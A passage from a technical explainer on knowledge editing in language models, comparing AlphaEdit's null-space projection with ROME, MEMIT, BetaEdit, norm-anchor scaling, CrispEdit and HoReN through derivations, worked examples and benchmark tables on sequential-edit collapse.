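*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses null spaces with the same kind of model. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to language models that take images as input. Each task has its own prompt generator, which later tasks can't overwrite. The tasks share the projector, a small network that translates image features into the language model's input space, and null-space projection protects its linear layers.

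## How does AlphaEdit change a fact without disturbing others?

AlphaEdit, the model-editing method of Fang and colleagues, computes a weight change that stores new facts in a language model and confines that change to directions the model barely uses for its other knowledge. In their tests, it stored nearly all of 2,000 facts, but it also changed the answers to many closely related questions.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

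Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". An edit replaces the object, for instance with "baseball".

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, holds such facts. They tested it on 1,000 facts it could complete correctly. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, and the feed-forward layers contributed far more to this effect than attention did.

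A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The second matrix, W, maps a vector k to v = Wk. In the key-value view, k is a key that identifies what the text is about, and v is the value stored under that key. One matrix can store many key-value pairs, as long as Wk is close to the right value for each key.

The key mainly identifies the subject, although Fang and colleagues describe it as encoding both the subject and the relation. These methods read the key at the subject's last token. In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the relation comes after that token, and a token's representation depends only on that token and those before it. The value therefore has to encode both the relation and the object. As a result, an edit to the Space Needle's city changes what the layer returns for the Space Needle regardless of the question.

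### Editing by least squares

Rank-one model editing (ROME), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, changes one fact at a time. It computes the key k by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over several texts that end with the subject. It keeps the weights fixed while using gradient descent to find the value v, an output vector that makes the model predict the new object. It then calculates the weight change with a formula.

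Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve, and those of V₀ their values. ROME solves:

minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² subject to Ŵk = v

The new fact must be exactly right, and the old ones should change as little as possible. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which replaces the strict condition with a second sum of squared errors. With the new keys and values in K₁ and V₁, its objective is:

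minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this relaxation as the main difference between the two methods and the reason MEMIT has an exact formula for a whole batch of edits.

The formula follows from the assumption that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. The best fit to the old and new pairs together satisfies:

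(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing R = V₁ − WK₁ for the error on the new facts before the edit, gives:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so MEMIT estimates K₀K₀ᵀ by averaging kkᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplying the result by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old knowledge better but makes storing new facts less reliable. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

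The usual test is CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues compiled. One of its edits moves Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland. Three scores compare the probabilities of the two objects:

- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the new object (Poland) is more probable than the original one (Mexico).
- Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts.
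- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as Guadalajara, on which the true object (Mexico) is still more probable.

A model whose probabilities had become random would score about 50% on all three.

MEMIT stored 10,000 of these statements in GPT-J in a single batch with 98.9% efficacy, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Sequential editing, where edits arrive one batch after another, is harder. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT made 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, and specificity declined throughout, but MEMIT lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

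### Confining the edit to a null space

Fang and colleagues argue that MEMIT's objective forces a trade-off, because fitting the new facts better can make the model preserve the old ones less well. AlphaEdit drops the old facts from the objective and protects them with a projection.

It estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from the same kind of sample as MEMIT. (Fang and colleagues call the samples facts, although the MEMIT paper, which they cite, describes ordinary text.) Like Adam-NSCL, it then looks for the directions in which the old keys have the least energy. It discards every eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalue, the energy along it, is above 0.01, and puts the rest in the columns of a matrix Û. The projection is:

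P = ÛÛᵀ

For any weight change Δ, the product ΔPK₀ is close to zero, so (W + ΔP)K₀ stays close to WK₀.

Adam-NSCL projects the weight update at every training step, whereas AlphaEdit projects a weight change that it computes in a single step. AlphaEdit uses gradient descent only to find the new values.

If Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits, the objective is:

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

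The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the weight change small, and the third discourages changes to earlier edits. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero, and using the fact that P = Pᵀ = P², gives:

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Collecting the terms in ΔP gives the weight change that AlphaEdit applies:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Earlier edits therefore get weaker protection than the model's original knowledge. A later edit can still alter them if that reduces the total enough.

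For a single edit with no earlier ones, all three formulas simplify to a similar form. Here r = v − Wk is the error to correct, and C is the method's estimate of K₀K₀ᵀ:

| Method | Weight change |
|---|---|
| ROME | r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) |
| MEMIT | r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k) |
| AlphaEdit | r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk) |

MEMIT also gives old knowledge some protection, because multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks an edit along heavily used directions, much like OWM's soft projector. AlphaEdit's P is all-or-nothing, like GPM's projector, and either removes the edit's component along a direction entirely or leaves it unchanged.

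### Two small edits

Suppose a layer takes keys with three entries and produces a single output, using the weights (2, 1, 0). The old keys have energies of 100, 1 and 0.005 along the three axes. Only the third energy is below the cut-off, so P keeps only the third entry of a vector.

The first new fact has the key (1, 0, 3). The layer outputs 2 for it and should output 5, so r is 3. The projected key is (0, 0, 3), and the weight change is 3 × (0, 0, 3) / (1 + 9) = (0, 0, 0.9). The output rises to 4.7, short of 5 because of the penalty on the size of the change. MEMIT would also have moved the weights almost entirely along the third axis, but reached 5.0.

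The difference appears with a second fact, whose key is (0, 2, 1) and whose output should be 5.1. After the first edit, the output for this key is 2.9, so r is 2.2. The third axis is the only free direction, and the first edit already depends on it. AlphaEdit's weight change is (0, 0, 2.2 / (1 + 1 + 9)) = (0, 0, 0.2). The last row of the table shows what MEMIT's formula would give from the same starting point, including a term for the first edit.

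| Stage | Old key (1, 1, 0) | Similar key (1, 0, 2) | First fact (target 5) | Second fact (target 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First edit, AlphaEdit | 3 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Second edit, AlphaEdit | 3 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Second edit, MEMIT | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

MEMIT nearly stores the second fact, but it moves the weights along the second axis, which changes the output for the old key. AlphaEdit keeps that output unchanged but mostly fails to store the fact. A real layer has thousands of directions, so more of a new key usually lies outside the directions used by old keys than in this example.

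The similar key was not among the old keys. Its column shows its output rising with the first fact's, because the two keys resemble each other.

### Two thousand edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. They used GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. Fluency measures how varied the word sequences are in the text a model generates, so repetition lowers it.

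| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | Unedited | 7.85% | 10.58% | 89.48% | 635 |
| LLaMA3 | MEMIT | 65.65% | 64.65% | 51.56% | 437 |
| LLaMA3 | AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 94.22% | 67.88% | 622 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.22% | 18.56% | 83.11% | 622 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55% | 95.50% | 63.64% | 546 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.75% | 96.38% | 75.48% | 619 |
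| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.23% | 24.34% | 78.53% | 627 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.70% | 85.82% | 60.50% | 477 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.50% | 93.95% | 66.39% | 598 |

On LLaMA3, MEMIT's scores are near the 50% that random probabilities would produce, and its fluency is very low. The edited model seems to have broken down rather than merely learned the new facts badly. On GPT-J, MEMIT already stored 98.55% of the facts, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve on that score, and its main advantage was 12 points of specificity. The average improvement of 36.7% that Fang and colleagues report probably comes largely from cases where the other methods collapsed.

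RECT, which limits the size of weight changes, came closest to AlphaEdit on specificity. It scored 61.4% on LLaMA3, 72.2% on GPT-J and 65.1% on GPT-2 XL, where it was only about a point below AlphaEdit.

How the edits are batched seems to matter more than their number. MEMIT's specificity on GPT-J was 63.6% after 2,000 edits in 20 batches, but in the original MEMIT paper it was 73.7% after 10,000 edits in one batch, close to AlphaEdit's 75.5%. Projection may therefore help much less when all the new facts are available at once, though a direct comparison is needed to confirm this.

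AlphaEdit also preserved abilities largely unrelated to the edits. On six language tasks, including judging grammar and the sentiment of film reviews, LLaMA3 performed as well after 3,000 edits as before, while the other methods' scores approached zero after 2,000. AlphaEdit's performance does decline over much longer sequences of edits. The projection adds almost no time: a batch of 100 edits to LLaMA3 took 223.2 seconds with AlphaEdit and 222.5 with MEMIT.

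A model can score high on efficacy without having absorbed a fact and its consequences. MQuAKE, another benchmark, contains questions whose answers follow from an edited fact in several steps. With GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored only 5.0 on it and MEMIT scored 3.4. In a separate example, an edit changed the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When MEMIT made the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote disjointed fragments about seas and islands. When AlphaEdit made it, the model wrote readable travel advice but wrongly named Bari as the capital of Romania.

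### Why similar facts still change

Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit leaves the layer's output unchanged on the preserved keys. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover all other facts, and specificity on LLaMA3 still fell by almost 22 points.

AlphaEdit's protection applies only to the keys in the sample. When Fang and colleagues cut the sample to a tenth of its usual size, LLaMA3's specificity after editing fell from 67.88% to 56.12%, while efficacy fell only from 98.90% to 95.21%. A smaller sample misses directions that other facts use, and AlphaEdit then treats those directions as free to change. Specificity was still rising slightly at the full 100,000 samples, so even that many may not be enough.

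The cut-off weakens the guarantee further because it treats directions with eigenvalues of up to 0.01 as free. If K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over 100,000 keys, as in the paper's formulas, their total energy along a free direction is at most 0.01, which is negligible. If it is an average, as in MEMIT's estimate, the total could be as high as 1,000. A weight change of length 1 along that direction would then shift the output for a typical old key by up to 0.1.

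Most of the damage probably comes from similarity between keys. After a single edit with key k, the output for another key q changes by:

r × (qᵀPk) / (1 + kᵀPk)

This is zero only if the two keys do not overlap within the free directions. Overlap is likely for CounterFact's specificity prompts, because their subjects resemble the edited one and share its original object. If Guadalajara's key overlaps with Acolman's there, changing Acolman's country to Poland also shifts the model's answer for Guadalajara towards Poland. Some overlap is necessary, however, because rephrasing a prompt changes the key slightly, and the edit generalises only if it carries over to the new key. AlphaEdit has no term that distinguishes a rephrased prompt from a prompt about a similar subject.

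Two other results fit this explanation. When Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on single edits, it lowered GPT-J's specificity from 83.0% to 78.9%, so some spillover occurs even without a long sequence of edits. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset whose specificity questions are about unrelated topics, LLaMA3 scored 31.9% before editing, 32.6% after AlphaEdit and 18.5% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit thus seems to protect distant facts well and nearby ones only partly, although Meng, Bau and colleagues warn that this ZsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

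Spillover can also build up across layers. AlphaEdit changes five layers of LLaMA3, and if the edit to the first layer slightly changes the representation of a similar subject, that subject's keys also change in the next four.

CounterFact's specificity score doesn't measure damage to other facts about the edited subject, because none of its prompts test them. These facts are the most exposed to an edit, since the key mainly identifies the subject. To help protect them, ROME penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a" while it searches for the new value.

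### The 2026 reproduction

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the 2,000-edit experiments with the published code. Their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores on CounterFact were all within about a point of the originals. On LLaMA3, efficacy was 99.25% and specificity was 68.96%. The ZsRE results also matched closely. The largest gap was about two points, on GPT-2 XL.

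The study tested only AlphaEdit at this scale, so it confirms AlphaEdit's scores but not its lead over MEMIT. No one has yet independently checked MEMIT's collapse on LLaMA3, which accounts for the most striking comparison in the original paper.

The scores for generated text did not match. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about an edited subject resembles a reference text about the new object. Each cell shows the score before and after editing:

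| Model | Fluency: original | Fluency: reproduction | Consistency: original | Consistency: reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 635 → 622 | 569 → 569 | 24.14 → 32.40 | 3.55 → 3.44 |
| GPT-2 XL | 627 → 598 | 526 → 547 | 31.88 → 39.38 | 2.89 → 2.57 |
| GPT-J | 622 → 619 | 515 → 522 | 29.74 → 42.08 | 14.90 → 15.44 |

The reproduction's scores were low even before editing, which suggests a problem with how the code generates or scores text. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the function that generates text for several prompts at once, which may mishandle prompts of different lengths. When they replaced it with a standard one and ran each prompt separately, the unedited models' consistency rose close to the original figures. The edited models' consistency stayed low, and their text was still incoherent.

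So either another fault remains in the code, or 2,000 edits damage a model's writing in a way that the original paper missed. The second would be a serious problem for AlphaEdit, and the close match on the other CounterFact scores doesn't rule it out. Those scores only compare the probabilities of two objects, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

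## How many edits can null-space methods absorb?

AlphaEdit's original tests stop at 3,000 edits. In longer tests, it broke down on LLaMA3 somewhere between 2,000 and 7,000 edits, but on GPT-J it could still store most new facts after 10,000. The best-supported explanation is that the edits make the weights grow until the model stops working. Limiting this growth let AlphaEdit make more than 20,000 edits without any change to its null space.

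### The stress test to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan extended their reproduction to 10,000 CounterFact edits and tested the models' general abilities after every 1,000. They used the original paper's language tasks and added three more:

- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.
- XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. A well-calibrated model refuses only the unsafe ones.

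The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

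LLaMA3 kept most of its abilities for 3,000 edits and had lost them by 7,000. The edited model's XSTest score of 0.33 is what a model would get by treating every prompt alike, if safe and unsafe prompts are equally common and the score averages over both kinds, so it seems to have stopped distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones. The score doesn't show whether it answered everything, refused everything or wrote nonsense, so it isn't evidence that editing made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests. The other three models scored only about 0.4 before editing, so their scores had little room to fall.

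LLaMA3.2, with 3 billion parameters, broke down much earlier. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits, and its BoolQ score from 0.58 to 0.07 after 2,000. Its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97% at that point, so the editing scores did not reflect the decline. GPT-J's BoolQ score rose only slightly, from 0.57 before editing to 0.60 after 10,000 edits, though its MMLU and HellaSwag scores were low throughout.

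The CounterFact results are harder to believe. Efficacy was as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA3.2 (3 billion) | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop at 5,000 edits may mean the null space is filling up, but they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A faulty evaluation at 5,000 edits seems a more likely cause of the drop, because LLaMA3's efficacy at that point was no better than chance while its MMLU score was still 0.52, and its efficacy then rose as its other abilities disappeared.

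Two other studies contradict the 5,000-edit figures. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured 95.9% efficacy for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, using a stricter test. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) measured 97.1% on GPT-2 XL.

### Models with a different design

After 2,000 edits to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.8%. Specificity was 80.0%, four points below the unedited model, which is a smaller drop than on any of the three original models.

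On Gemma-2, with 2 billion parameters, efficacy reached only 45.3%, and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. On ZsRE, accuracy on the edited questions fell from 10.9% to 0.4%. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the token's representation. Suresh and Hariharan think this undermines the null-space guarantee, but an edit that leaves the layer's output for an old key unchanged also leaves the normalised output unchanged. The normalisation is more likely to interfere with writing the new value, because AlphaEdit assumes that the layer's output is added directly to the token's representation. Suresh and Hariharan may also have chosen the layers poorly, since they used a rule of thumb.

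Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 46.4% on efficacy before editing and 48.9% afterwards. The test looks faulty, though, so these scores are weak evidence about whether AlphaEdit works on Phi-3. The unedited model gave Paris and Berlin almost the same tiny probability after "The capital of France is", although it wrote accurate text in free generation. Its tokenizer splits "Paris" and the space before it into two tokens, and the first is probably just a space, which would also come before "Berlin".

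### Where other studies put the breaking point

Two more papers tested AlphaEdit on long sequences of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as the first checkpoint where the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity is 60 or less. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses the geometric mean of three similar scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

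| Study | Model and dataset | Edits per step | AlphaEdit's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Hariharan | LLaMA3, CounterFact | 100 | Abilities collapse between 5,000 and 7,000 |
| Liu, Liu and Li | LLaMA3, CounterFact | 1 | 97.3% efficacy at 300, 0% at 5,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA3, CounterFact | 1 | Collapse at 4,000 |
| Fang, Xie and Ran | LLaMA-3.1, ZsRE | 1 | 0.82 at 2,000, 0.10 at 5,000, 0.08 at 10,000 |

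In all these studies, AlphaEdit fails on 8-billion-parameter LLaMA models within several thousand edits, but the scores are not comparable. Liu, Liu and Li count an edit as successful only if the new object is the most probable of all possible answers. A model with random probabilities scores about 0% on that test and 50% on the usual CounterFact test, so the same collapse can produce either score depending on the test.

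The scores for unrelated questions are also defined differently. Fang, Xie and Ran measure locality, or whether an answer is the same as before editing. It fell from 0.65 to 0.03 between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. Specificity on ZsRE usually measures whether the answer is correct, and unedited LLaMA3 scores only about 32% on it.

The model matters as well. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit's locality was 0.74 on LLaMA-3.1 but 0.95 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

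### Leakage through an approximate null space

Because AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, each edit changes the old outputs slightly. Liu, Liu and Li call this knowledge leakage and measure it as:

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

Here Δ is the sum of all edits so far. Over the course of 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't use null-space projection.

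The total leakage depends on how the edits combine. If the old keys' total energy along every free direction is at most 0.02 (the cut-off in the published code), the leakage is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, times the length of the total weight change Δ. If a hundred edits of length 1 are at right angles to one another, Δ has length 10 and the leakage is at most 1.4. If they all point the same way, Δ has length 100 and the leakage can reach 14. Leakage therefore does serious damage only when Δ is large.

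Merging edits from several sources can cause a different kind of leakage. Sugawara and Okada simulated ten institutions that each made 500 edits to GPT-2 XL, then combined the changes with CollabEdit, an existing method. Each institution's change stayed within the approximate null space, but the merged change left it because CollabEdit multiplies each change by a matrix that can move it out of that space. The part outside the space had 14% of the merged change's length. Efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one editor made all the changes. Sugawara and Okada's own merging rule keeps the merged change inside the space and reached 94.7% efficacy.

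### BetaEdit and the projector that never changes

Fang, Xie and Ran blame AlphaEdit's collapse on its fixed projector, which can't protect directions that later edits come to depend on. This would explain why earlier edits fail, but not directly why locality collapses, since locality questions concern knowledge the model had before editing. AlphaEdit also already partly protects earlier edits, because its objective penalises changes to their outputs.

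When Liu, Liu and Li removed that penalty from their own null-space method, efficacy on LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits fell from 95.6% to 0%, and the MMLU score fell from 59.8% to 10.0%. The penalty protects general abilities as well as earlier edits because it steers new edits away from directions that earlier ones used.

Suppose a layer has one output, two edits each need to correct an error of 1, and their keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1). If an identity matrix represents the old knowledge, MEMIT's formula gives weight changes of (0.5, 0) and (0.33, 0.33). Adding a term for the first edit to the formula makes the second change (0.2, 0.4), which alters the first weight, the one both keys use, by less. The total change then has length 0.81 instead of 0.90.

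Liu, Liu and Li prove that such a penalty always reduces the total weight change if no two edits change the weights in opposing directions. This condition is plausible when every edit has a different subject, as in the usual benchmarks, but it can fail when several edits share a subject. Overlap between keys can also make editing fail. When Liu, Liu and Li took the key from the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on LLaMA3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and 0% after 2,000, even with the penalty.

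Their method, BetaEdit, changes AlphaEdit in two ways. It puts MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old knowledge back into the objective, to control leakage, and it recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. If C is the weighted matrix K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of KᵢKᵢᵀ over earlier edits, the update is:

Δ = RKᵀP(λ₂I + (KKᵀ + C)P)⁻¹

P now projects onto the directions where C has little energy, and the constant λ₂ limits the size of the change. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact, with one edit per step. The version of MEMIT used here also penalizes changes to earlier edits.

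| Method | LLaMA3, 5,000 | LLaMA3, 10,000 | GPT-J, 5,000 | GPT-J, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with history | 87.1% | 0% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 96.6% | 86.0% |
| BetaEdit, no leakage penalty | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| BetaEdit, projector never updated | 0% | 0% | 96.2% | 81.4% |

On LLaMA3, removing either change caused a complete collapse, so both leakage and the fixed projector seem to matter. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On GPT-J, removing either change made little difference.

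On LLaMA3, MEMIT with a penalty for changing earlier edits still worked after 5,000 edits, when AlphaEdit had failed. Strict projection may have hurt AlphaEdit by confining all the edits to the directions that old keys use least, where the edits overlap more. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to earlier edits, which may explain some of its lead over MEMIT in the 2,000-edit tests.

Even with BetaEdit, LLaMA3's specificity on the stricter test fell from 21.8% to 10.2% after 10,000 edits. General ability declined much less, with the MMLU score falling from 60.1% after 300 edits to 57.4% after 10,000.

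### Growth in the weights

Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace the collapse to a feedback loop, in which larger weights lead the editor to choose larger new values, and storing these values makes the weights larger still. They start from an edit that replaces the old value v_old = Wk with v_new exactly and changes nothing at right angles to the key k. The squared size of the weight matrix after edit n is then:

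‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

This holds because the edit replaces only the part of W that acts on k, and that part has squared size ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖². For example, weights (3, 4) and key (2, 0) give an output of 6. To make the output 10, the edit changes the weights to (5, 4). Their squared length rises from 25 to 41, an increase of 16, which equals (100 − 36)/4.

The recurrence alone doesn't imply runaway growth. Liu, Zhu and colleagues add three assumptions, which they support with measurements:

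- The keys keep roughly the same length, so 1/‖k‖² is close to a constant K.
- The average squared lengths of the old and new values both increase linearly with ‖W‖², with slopes s_old and s_new.
- The slope is steeper for the new values, so s_new > s_old.

On average, each edit then multiplies ‖W‖² by ρ = 1 + K(s_new − s_old), apart from a constant term. Since ρ is greater than 1, ‖W‖² grows exponentially. If ρ were 1.001, ‖W‖² would grow about 2.7-fold in 1,000 edits and 148-fold in 5,000. During MEMIT editing of LLaMA3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the weights' size did rise in nearly a straight line.

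AlphaEdit doesn't meet the starting condition exactly, because it projects the edit and penalises its size. Projection could even speed up growth, since an edit can use only the part of the key in the free directions. If that part has a tenth of the key's squared length, storing the same correction exactly requires a weight change with about three times the norm needed without projection.

The proposed remedy, norm-anchor scaling (NAS), gives every new value the same length. It makes 1,000 pilot edits to the unedited model, calculates a typical length τ for the new values, and rescales each later value v to τv/‖v‖. If growing weights make the old values longer than τ, each edit then shrinks the weights.

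The table shows AlphaEdit's scores after the full CounterFact sequence of 20,877 edits, one at a time:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA3 | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | AlphaEdit | 84.6% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
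| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | AlphaEdit with NAS | 90.4% | 55.1% | 73.2% |

On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit alone collapsed at 4,000 edits, but with NAS it had not collapsed after 20,000. NAS kept AlphaEdit's approximate null space and fixed projector, so neither makes collapse inevitable within 20,000 edits. This is the strongest evidence that weight growth is the immediate cause of collapse. AlphaEdit's efficacy on 1,000 separate single edits was one point higher with NAS, so NAS didn't work simply by weakening each edit.

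NAS also suppressed weight growth in MEMIT, but only postponed collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, which suggests that interference between edits can break a model without runaway growth. Making the updates smaller isn't enough either. When Liu, Liu and Li doubled MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old knowledge, the weights grew more slowly but the edits became less reliable.

The NAS experiments also help explain the incoherent text in the reproduction. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found the same low consistency for unedited LLaMA3 as Suresh and Hariharan did (3.55), but it rose to 31.88 after 20,877 edits with NAS. On Qwen2.5, plain AlphaEdit reached 33.45. Long editing therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's text incoherent, and a fault in the reproduction's code is now the more likely explanation.

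### CrispEdit: protecting the loss instead of the inputs

AlphaEdit blocks any change that affects a layer's output on old keys, even if the rest of the model ignores that part of the output. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, instead allow changes that barely affect the loss on a sample of ordinary text. For a small weight change Δθ, they approximate the harm as:

½ΔθᵀGΔθ

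G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which combines the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its weights with the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. An ordinary second-order approximation of the change in loss would also need a gradient term unless the model were at a minimum. The method removes that term by measuring harm with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss.

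For a model with billions of weights, G is far too large to store. CrispEdit uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which replaces each layer's block of G with two small matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. The curvature along a pair of input and output directions is the product of their eigenvalues. CrispEdit rotates the gradient into these directions, sets the high-curvature entries to zero and rotates it back.

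Suppose a layer's two inputs have energies of 100 and 0.01, and the loss's sensitivities to its two outputs are 1 and 0.0001. The weight from the first input to the first output then has a curvature of 100, and the other three weights have curvatures of 0.01 or less. With a cut-off of 0.05, CrispEdit blocks only the first of these weights, while AlphaEdit would block both weights from the first input.

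Ikram and colleagues prove that every change in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of G. This may not hold for the approximate versions, because CrispEdit can block a direction with weak inputs if the loss is sensitive enough to the output.

The table shows percentage scores after 3,000 edits to LLaMA3. The model wrote its answers freely, and another language model judged them. Many earlier tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the preceding words of the correct answer and so overstates success. CrispEdit trains on all the edits together, while CrispEdit-Seq receives them in batches and adds each batch to its curvature estimates. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

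| Dataset | Method | Correct edits, question-answering prompt | Correct edits, no such prompt | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Unedited | – | – | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
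| CounterFact | CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit clearly preserves general abilities better than AlphaEdit, but it isn't always better at storing facts. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, AlphaEdit got 73.9% of edits right without the question-answering prompt, while CrispEdit got 28.4%.

AlphaEdit's losses here also cast doubt on the claim that it is stable up to 3,000 edits. In the reproduction, LLaMA3's MMLU score had barely changed after 3,000 edits. The number of edits per step or the scoring method may explain the difference, and editing may damage performance in mathematics more easily than on the tasks in the reproduction.

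With curvature estimates already computed, CrispEdit took about four minutes to make the ZsRE edits, while AlphaEdit took over seven hours. CrispEdit also needed only about 100 text samples to preserve general abilities well. Ikram and colleagues report that it scales well to 10,000 ZsRE edits, but they tested the version that trains on all the edits together, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles a long sequence of edits.

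### HoReN: storing edits outside the weights

Fang, Xie and Ran avoid the problem by freezing the model's weights. Their method, HoReN, attaches a list of edits to one layer. Each edit has a key, taken from the layer's activations on the edited prompt, and a trained value. When a new prompt closely matches a stored key, HoReN adds that edit's value to the layer's output, and otherwise the model runs unchanged.

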